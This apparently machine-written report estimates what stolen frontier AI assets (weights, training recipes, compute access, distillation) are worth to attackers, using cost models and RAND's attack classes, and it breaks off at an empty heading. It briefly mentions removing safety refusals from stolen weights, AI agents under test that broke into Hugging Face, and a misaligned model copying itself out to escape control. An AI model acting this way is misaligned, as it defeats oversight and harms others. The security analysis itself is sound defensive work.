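# What frontier AI assets are worth to attackers, and how much attackers would spend to get them

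## What attackers might take, and how its value turns into a budget

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Building one is expensive, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep much of what goes into it secret. Criminals, rival firms and governments have reasons to want those secrets. How well a developer needs to guard them depends partly on how much an attacker would spend to get them, which depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

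To estimate an attacker's gain, an analyst values the stolen asset, discounts that value for the chance of failure and possible punishment, and compares the result with what such operations cost. Stolen models have no open market, so the analyst must rely on indirect evidence such as training costs, court awards and past espionage cases.

### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because one file holds the result of all the chips, data and improvements in method that went into training. A competitor without the file has to pay for all of that again. According to RAND, a thief with the file also needs the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief also needs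 computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That cost is negligible for a small group with a few questions, but a thief who wants to serve millions of customers still needs a data centre.

A training recipe is the set of methods and know-how that a developer uses to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this material "algorithmic insights". It can run to tens of thousands of lines of code or fit into a few sentences of conversation. A weights file gives its holder a working model at once, while a recipe gives the ability to build models, possibly several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its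 answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. They would have needed chips, data and engineers to do that training, though a thief without those can still sell the recipe to somebody who has them.

Computing access is the unauthorised use of a developer's chips, or of a model running on them. The intruder takes nothing away, and the benefit ends when the developer notices and cuts off access. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes a case of this kind that Anthropic was investigating in April 2026. A small group from a private online forum had reportedly gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to 40 large technology firms because it feared how hackers might use it.

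Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't fit neatly among these assets. The distiller queries the model, often through accounts that break the developer's terms, and gets an imitation of its abilities without obtaining the weights. The distinction matters because American officials now use the word "stealing" for both distillation and the theft of weights. In July 2026, as Lawfare reported, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". Distillation also makes stealing the weights less valuable to a firm that can get a decent imitation without them.

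### The buyers

Criminals want money, whether from resale, extortion or using a model in fraud. They have posted one of the few public prices for material stolen from an AI company. In May 2026, hackers calling themselves TeamPCP offered nearly 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000, according to ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion* (2026). They said the material included internal data for training and fine-tuning, and threatened to publish everything unless someone bought it within a week. Mistral confirmed a breach but said the material was not part of its core source code. The very low price is a poor guide to what frontier weights are worth, because it is what sellers in a hurry asked for goods of disputed quality.

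Rival firms want a cheaper way to build a competitive product. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they extracted billions of tokens of text. The NSA described the campaigns as "industrial-scale" in the advisory's title.

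States may want a model for intelligence work, for weapons or to help their own industry, and they can value it highly without earning any money from it. States and firms are often hard to separate. The three agencies thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. A company that shares its gains with a government, or gets help from one, has a different budget from a company on its own.

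The same asset can therefore be worth very different amounts to different attackers. A ransomware gang can do little with a recipe for training a model across thousands of chips. A large technology company that already has the chips might prefer the recipe to the weights, because it would have trouble selling a product that is recognizably another company's model.

### The break-even rule

An attack pays, on average, if

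*pV − C − R > 0*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is the value in use, *C* is what the attacker spends and *R* is the risk cost. Value in use means what this particular holder can gain from the asset after paying to run it. The risk cost is the expected harm from arrest, sanctions, retaliation or exposure, expressed in money. The attacker spends *C* and bears *R* whether or not the attack works, and collects *V* only if it does, which is why *p* multiplies *V* alone. (The chance of getting caught is already inside *R*.)

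Moving *C* to the other side gives the break-even budget, *pV − R*, which is the most an attacker could spend without expecting a loss.

Suppose a rival firm could gain $50 million from a stolen model, has a one in five chance of getting it, and puts its risk cost at $2 million. The expected gain is $10 million, and subtracting the risk cost leaves a break-even budget of $8 million. If the operation costs $3 million, the firm comes out $5 million ahead on average. If the developer improves its defences so that the chance of success falls to one in ten, the expected gain drops to $5 million and the break-even budget to $3 million, so the same operation only breaks even. Below a 4% chance of success, the budget is negative because the expected gain is less than the risk cost, and the attack isn't worthwhile even if the operation itself costs nothing.

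The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. *V* should count only what the thief gains over the best alternative available without the theft. Often that is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so a thief who steals a closed model mostly gets its capabilities sooner than they otherwise would.

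A larger operation is more likely to succeed, so *p* also rises with *C*. The $8 million in the example is correct only if the chance of success is still one in five at that level of spending. If the chance is higher, the analyst has to recalculate. Break-even is an upper limit, and an attacker may spend less, since a firm that can do the job for $3 million has no reason to spend $8 million.

The rule also assumes that attackers are indifferent to risk, so they value a one in five chance of $50 million the same as a certain $10 million. A state running many operations a year can accept that risk, but a criminal group with only $8 million in savings probably can't, and will spend well below its ceiling.

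### Cost, loss, worth and spending

Public discussion of AI theft tends to slide between four different sums of money.

The developer's cost is the easiest figure to find. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. That spending matters to a thief only as a guide to the replacement cost, which is what it would cost to build an equivalent honestly today. A thief saves that amount only if they could have built the model and would otherwise have done so.

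The developer's loss is separate from the attacker's gain, because stealing a file copies it and the developer can go on selling the model. The developer may lose almost nothing in sales if an intelligence service uses the weights quietly, but may lose far more than the training run cost if a competitor uses them to catch up. These are private losses, which exclude the harm to everyone else.

*V* is what the asset is worth to the thief, and *C* is what the thief will actually spend. The rule should use marginal cost for *C*, meaning the extra expense of one more operation. Analysts often make the mistake of adding up the market prices of the tools an attack would need. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a certain kind of flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. One more operation costs much less than that for a state agency that already has a stock of such tools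 and the staff to use them. States are therefore more dangerous than market prices suggest, and a modest prize can be worth a state's trouble when it would not be worth a newcomer's.

The firm in the example could be considering a model that cost $200 million to train. Its theft might cost the developer $20 million in lost customers, bring the thief $50 million, and take $3 million to carry out. These figures can all be true at once, and nobody could derive one from another without knowing much more about the thief.

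### Five classes of operation

RAND's scale of operational capacity is the usual way to judge what kind of attack a break-even budget of, say, $8 million could buy. It sorts attacks into five classes by their staff, time, money and access. RAND published the scale in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced it unchanged in 2026.

| Class | Staff | Duration | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
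|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
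| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

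RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection that should stop it. Some developers have committed to withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

The dollar figures describe attackers' capacity and are not prices. RAND drew up the classes in consultation with experts, in a study for which it interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It calls the classes thresholds along a continuum. It did not value a model or ask what a buyer would pay for one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. The $1 billion beside OC5 is therefore the size of the largest operation that RAND's scale allows for, not an estimate of what some government would pay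 for a set of weights.

RAND's work considers incentives in only one place. The experts also scored how feasible various attack methods were for each class, from 1 to 5, and RAND asked them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. The scores therefore include an informal judgement about *C* and *R*, but no figure for *V* accompanies them.

The budgets also seem to leave a lot out. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year on at most $10 million, or $100,000 each, which would barely cover their pay in many countries. That budget makes sense only because RAND assumes "vast infrastructure" that somebody has already paid for, so its figures are closer to marginal costs than to the full cost of building such a capability. RAND adds that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. A hundred at the full budget would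 cost $1 billion.

Money alone doesn't move an attacker up the scale either. The firm with $8 million to spend has an OC4 budget, but it lacks legal cover from a government and the means to intercept a country's communications, which RAND counts among the resources of an OC4 operation. The disgruntled employee may have almost no budget, but RAND still puts him in OC3 because he already has access and because keeping him out takes about as much investment as keeping out a criminal syndicate.

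### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND said that at least one of the most capable models of the time had leaked irreversibly, "and arguably two". Both statements can be true, because weights can leak without a break-in.

RAND's clear case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta began offering to approved researchers in early 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that soon after Meta opened applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package, four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The arguable case is a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. A minor case outside the frontier involves Anlatan, the company behind the image generator NovelAI, which sent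 a takedown notice over leaked copies of its weights. A user quotes the notice in the Hugging Face forum thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. An analyst can learn very little about attack budgets from these cases. Whoever posted LLaMA gave it away for free, so they weren't seeking revenue from it.

The prominent incidents of 2026 involved other assets. In January a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. The Washington Times (2026) reported it as the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* refers to seven categories of trade secrets, so the case falls under know-how. In March Anthropic accidentally published product code, 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces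 AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The Mythos affair in April involved access to a running model, the Mistral extortion in May involved code and internal data, and the accusations against Chinese firms in July and September involved distillation.

Developers can take some comfort from this, but the public record would look much the same if a few thefts had gone undetected or unannounced. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also have no duty to disclose incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make that point about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI identified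 its own models as the cause five days later.

Even when a case does become public, it can take years. The trial evidence against Ding covered events from May 2022 to about April 2023. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and the jury reached its verdict in January 2026. At that pace, a theft of weights in the middle of 2025 would not produce a conviction until early 2028.

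## What it would cost to build the same model

Estimates of *V* usually start with replacement cost, and courts use a similar measure, avoided development cost, in trade-secret cases. Outsiders can roughly estimate replacement cost if they know how much computation went into the model, how fast the chips were and what such chips rent for.

How much a thief saves depends on how much of the developer's work they would otherwise have had to repeat. The lowest figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. A higher figure covers all research computing, including trial runs, abandoned ideas and unreleased models. The highest, for full development, adds the pay of researchers and engineers. The lowest and highest figures for the same model can easily differ by a factor of ten. People who quote the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the final run, as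 Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI.

### The final training run

Researchers measure training in operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch's formula turns operations into dollars:

*dollars = operations ÷ (chip peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

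Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total operations in the training run by that number gives the chip-hours the run needs.

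Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. If utilisation is only 15%, the same run takes 187 million chip-hours and costs about $560 million at $3 per chip-hour.

Neither case is extreme. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most of training and prices of $1.50 to $3. The cheapest combination of those assumptions gives $120 million, and cost estimates based on the same number of operations can differ almost fivefold.

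Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, adds more uncertainty. The model has to write out many attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than reading existing text does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 10^26 operations went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half ran at 35%, the run would cost about $360 million at $2 an hour, instead of $160 million. Outsiders usually don't know how a developer split its operations between the stages, which makes any cost estimate for a recent model much less certain.

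The formula also assumes that the developer rents its chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, preferred to estimate what a run costs a developer that owns them. They counted the electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run, assuming that it loses about 28% a year because newer chips offer more speed for the money. At that rate, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, costs its owner about $1.10 an hour before electricity.

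This method gave $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, which would account for RAND's figure of $78 million for GPT-4. RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million, more than six times the owner's cost. Google trained that model on chips it designed itself, which it gets for much less than other companies pay for comparable hardware.

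The rental figure is usually better for valuing a theft because it is closer to what the thief would have paid. A thief can't get Google's chips at Google's price. Some buyers can't rent at the scale they need and would have to buy the hardware outright. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware behind GPT-4 at $800 million, twenty times the cost of using it for the training run. The buyer would still own the chips afterwards, so most of that $800 million isn't a cost of the model, but the buyer would need the full amount up front.

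### What the newest models cost

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models, each among the ten largest of its time. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

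A chart in *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, uses Epoch's database up to July 2026 and shows that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That would be about $400 million, compared with the roughly $740 million the earlier trend would have reached by then. Either growth has slowed or the most expensive recent runs are missing from the public data.

The formula gives a similar answer. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, that is $800 million in rent, or about $400 million for an owner if owning again costs half as much.

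In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a better basis for estimating training costs. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their computing have typically been too high. By the formula, each model under that threshold cost at most $160 million to train at the favourable settings and $560 million at the unfavourable ones. Many cost less, since Kaplan said that many used considerably less computing than that. In 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

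Kaplan's total appears to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter to that effect. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 high-end chips' worth of computing, and cut that to about 25,000 chips' worth after Kaplan's statement.

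Nesov also noticed that Kaplan said "most", which leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5, which would cost about $480 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. This is one informed outsider's guess, but the possibility is worth taking seriously in an analysis of theft, because attackers are likely to want the strongest models most, and Kaplan's ceiling may not cover them.

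Even $480 million is small compared with what these companies spend on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for running models for customers, but a lot also goes into research that isn't counted in the cost of a final training run.

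### From one run to a development bill

Companies rarely say how much of their computing goes to final training runs. Epoch AI first estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development. It worked from press reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses, and estimated that renting the chips for the final runs of the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 would have cost about $500 million.

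In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on research computing. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the final training runs. They allowed for a one-quarter delay, because a company pays for the research some months before releasing the model.

| Company | Research computing over one year | Share spent on final runs |
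|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Dividing the cost of a run by one of these shares gives a rough figure for the research computing behind it. For a $160 million run, that figure is $1.7 billion at OpenAI's share, $1.3 billion at Z.ai's and $0.7 billion at MiniMax's. A cost above $1 billion is therefore plausible for a model trained with 10^26 operations, although MiniMax's share gives a lower figure.

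MiniMax's share is also the least certain of the three. A large part of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. They call the 12% a lower bound because they could exclude Hailuo's training but not the research behind it.

The division is approximate for other reasons too. The shares compare a year of research computing with all the models a company released, so they don't describe any single model. Some of the research will have contributed to later models, and some to no model at all. The shares also measure dollars, and because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, research accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the money. Z.ai's disclosure covers only what it paid outside providers,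 so it leaves out any research it did on its own hardware.

When Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models in 2024, they assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The 2026 shares imply a multiple of between 4 and 10. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Cottier and colleagues were trying to count the work towards a single model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company did. But applying the older multiple to a current model would probably give too low an estimate.

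The gap between the cost of the final training run and the cost of the research can also widen while the run gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Staff costs come on top of this. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's replication of GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost, counting company shares as pay. Cottier's team had no payroll records, so they took the lists of contributors from the published papers, guessed how much of their time each person gave to the project, and applied typical industry salaries. GPT-3 had 25 contributors, GPT-4 had 284 and Gemini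 Ultra had 941.

If those proportions still held, staff costs would add between 40% and 96% to the cost of computing. Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating the proportions to later models, so the bottom row of this table is the least reliable.

| Version of the cost | For a model of 10^26 operations, at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour |
|---|---|
| Final training run | $160 million |
| All research computing | $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion |
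| Full development, including staff | $1.0 billion to $3.3 billion |

### What a follower can skip

Very few thieves would have had to pay the full amount. Much of a frontier developer's research goes into finding out which ideas work, and a company that comes later can often learn this for free. Denain and Wu list several ways: ideas spread through publications and rumours, competitors can train on a leading model's outputs or study its behaviour to work out how it was built, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

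If followers use less computing on experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. American agencies have accused Z.ai of distillation too, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because the estimates cover three companies and have wide error bars.

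The absolute sums are more persuasive than the shares. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, less than the $160 million cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations. Its models were not at the frontier, but a buyer who would accept a model close to it doesn't need OpenAI's budget.

For a rival with its own working methods, then, the saving from stolen weights may be little more than the final run. For a follower, it is the final run plus whatever research it couldn't pick up elsewhere. Only a newcomer with no access to published work would save the whole development bill, and it is hard to think of a real buyer in that position. (The research that a follower can't pick up elsewhere is also one way to value a stolen training recipe, as computing saved.)

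### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known example of a cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with a reported training cost of $5.576 million. It drew wide attention because it performed nearly as well as the best models of its time for what looked like a small fraction of the usual price.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training the model cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to train the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, 119,000 to extend the amount of text it could handle at once, and 5,000 for the later stages of training. The total was 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

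Some critics doubted the figure, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), but the number of chip-hours seems sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for the computing a model of this size requires to estimate about 2.5 million hours, within a tenth or so of what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper chips. OpenAI has also reported a run of about this size. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the company's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at the same rent.

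DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers the chip time for three stages of one successful training run, priced at a rental rate. It leaves out trial runs, failed experiments, salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster, so people were wrong to compare it with another company's annual research budget. If the final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at the three companies that Epoch studied, the research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That range is a guess, but it is probably closer to what DeepSeek spent developing the model.

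DeepSeek's final run is best compared with another final run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. It performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would cost $62 million, about eleven times DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's run was therefore much cheaper, but not by the factor of hundreds that a comparison with whole budgets would suggest.

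### When replacement cost is the wrong measure

To see what a theft is worth to different buyers, let *B* be what the model would earn its holder after running costs, *K* the replacement cost, and *S* what the buyer could gain from the best substitute, which is zero if there isn't one. Without the theft, the buyer would choose whichever is better, building the model for a gain of *B − K* or using the substitute for a gain of *S*. With the theft, the buyer gets *B*. The difference between the two is

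*V = min(K, B − S)*

so the theft is worth the replacement cost or the advantage over the substitute, whichever is smaller.

The same model, with the same training cost, can be worth different amounts to a thief depending on the thief's alternatives. Suppose a company would earn $300 million from a model that it could build for $160 million. If there is no substitute, stealing the model saves the company the $160 million it would have spent building it. If it could earn $200 million with an open-weight model instead, the theft is worth only $100 million. If it can't build the model at any price and has no substitute, the theft is worth the full $300 million.

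(Building also takes months. A company that loses money while it waits should add that loss to *K*.)

Replacement cost is most likely to overstate a model's value to ordinary companies and criminals, who have cheaper ways to get something nearly as good. They can download an open-weight model, pay for access to a closed one, or distil it. A fraud gang that would make $1 million from a stolen model was never going to build one, so the model is worth the same to the gang whether the developer spent $160 million or $1.7 billion on it.

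The cost of building the same model understates what stolen weights are worth to buyers who are short of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips to China. A run of 80 million chip-hours would take about four and a half years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, but about four and a half months on 25,000 chips. A company or government that can't assemble the larger cluster can't complete the $160 million run that quickly, however much money it has. It may still have enough chips to run the finished model, in which case stolen weights are worth whatever it can do with them beyond what the best open-weight alternative allows.

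Skill can be a constraint in the same way. A government with plenty of money and chips may lack people who have trained a model at this scale, and may be unable to hire them. The salary figures in a development budget apply only if such people are available at the going rate, which may be true in San Francisco but isn't true for a country under sanctions.

Developers should worry most about these buyers, and training cost is the poorest guide to what the weights are worth to them. A valuation of $160 million, based on the cost of the training run, will be too high for the fraud gang and could be far too low for the sanctioned state.

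Money that a developer has already spent doesn't make a model valuable either. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B secret, a thief who took it in early 2025 would not have saved $62 million, because by then DeepSeek had published a way to build a model at least as good for about a tenth of that. DeepSeek had also released its weights, so anyone could have downloaded an equivalent model. The cost of matching a model tends to fall over time, so an estimate of *K* has to use today's methods and prices.

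More computing power doesn't reliably produce a better model, even within one company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, which Kaplan published with his article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better result than its reasoning model o3 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps may not mean much. Even so, a thief who picked a target by the size of its pretraining run could end up with the weaker model.

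## What a thief could do with weights, training recipes or computing access

The value of a stolen asset to a thief who would never have built the model depends on what they could do with it after paying to run it. Selling a frontier model to the public, as its developer does, is probably one of the worst options for a thief, though it is the most obvious.

### Selling a stolen model

Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. Serving the public takes many chips, and large providers run them more cheaply than small ones. He argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for a stolen model that isn't yet public and offers the best performance for its price. In that case, he expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its own best model, unless bureaucracy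 slows it down. He calls the post "hastily written", but the reasoning holds up fairly well.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how far a thief could undercut the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. If all that spending had gone on serving customers, a thief who ran the models equally efficiently could have charged 45% less before losing money. Some of it paid for research, which leaves room for a larger discount, but a thief would probably run the models less efficiently.

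Offering a stolen model as a public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase, then test a suspect service by entering the passphrase.

A thief who sold the file wouldn't need a data centre. Banerjee thinks other countries might pay $100 million or more for it, though he isn't sure, because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. He assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) would be interested. The $100 million is a guess, not based on an actual sale. A buyer would also have to worry that the seller had kept a copy to sell to somebody else.

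An extortionist can ask the developer for money instead of looking for a buyer, as the hackers did with Mistral's code. The most the developer would pay is what it would lose if the thief published the model, which can be much more than the thief could earn by using it. But the developer can't check that the thief has deleted every copy, so it has good reason to pay much less, or nothing.

Banerjee's list also includes activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself elsewhere to escape its developer's control. The break-even rule is of little use for either, since neither is seeking money.

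### Using it in private

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can train those refusals away. A thief could skip that step by stealing a "helpful-only" version, which has no such safeguards. Developers commonly keep these versions for safety testing and research, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai. A criminal group could use one for fraud or hacking. But anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the group benefits from the theft only to the extent that the stolen model is more capable, even if the harm to its victims is far larger than that benefit.

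Intelligence agencies and armed forces have more to gain. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China would use stolen models to find unknown software flaws and write malware that is harder to detect. It notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models. A state could often rent a closed model through a front company, but the developer could read its questions and cut off its access. With the weights, the state could run the model in secret for as long as it liked.

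Banerjee sees the most value in models that developers haven't released, provided they speed up AI research. In his example, OpenAI uses a model called GPT-8 internally, making its research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the leaders. If an unreleased model doesn't help with research, he thinks it may not be worth much more than a public one.

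Anthropic, at least, is betting heavily on this kind of speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the plan in the company's share-offering documents as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves its own successors. By his reading, the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

A thief might not get the full benefit, however, because AI research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose a country's researchers spend half their time on work that the stolen model can do five times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments that it can't speed up. A ten-month project would then take six months, making research only about 1.7 times faster, because the five months of work would shrink to one but the five months of waiting would stay the same. A country short of chips, and therefore most tempted to steal, would probably spend more than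 half its time waiting.

Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. A state that expected only one chance might pass up today's models and wait to steal a model that could do research.

### When running the model is the main expense

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that stolen weights could become less valuable as models use more computing to answer each question. Reasoning models already do this by working through a problem at length before they reply.

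Ord imagines that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing used to run a model grows a hundredfold. His rule of thumb is that this would improve results about as much as 25 times more training. A thief who took the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which Ord said was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay running costs that were a hundred times higher, and these would far exceed the cost of training if the model were used at anything like the scale of a leading model.

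The first part of his scenario hasn't come true, since the most expensive publicly known training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's. But running models does cost much more than training them for anyone who wants to compete with the leading companies. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which cautions that the figure covers more than serving customers. Even if only half of that went to serving customers, a $480 million training run would equal about 5% of the cost of serving them.

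Ord's argument is much weaker for a thief with narrower aims. Simon Willison (2026) lists the price of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 10 billion output tokens a year would cost an intelligence agency $400,000. The agency would have to generate 4 trillion to match the cost of a $160 million training run. Hard problems cost more, and Ord mentions spending a thousand times the usual amount on a difficult piece of mathematics. But if a normal answer of 1,000 tokens costs four cents, a thousand times that is $40, which is very little for an agency looking for a software flaw that would cost $500,000 to buy.

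The argument also depends on when developers use the extra computing. They can use it during training instead, by having a model work on problems at great length and then training a new model to produce the same results quickly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It searched through thousands of possible moves, learned to predict the results of its own searches, and then used those predictions to search better. Anyone who stole the final weights would have got the benefit of all those searches without having to run them. Weights therefore become more valuable as developers rely more on this method.

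### What a recipe saves

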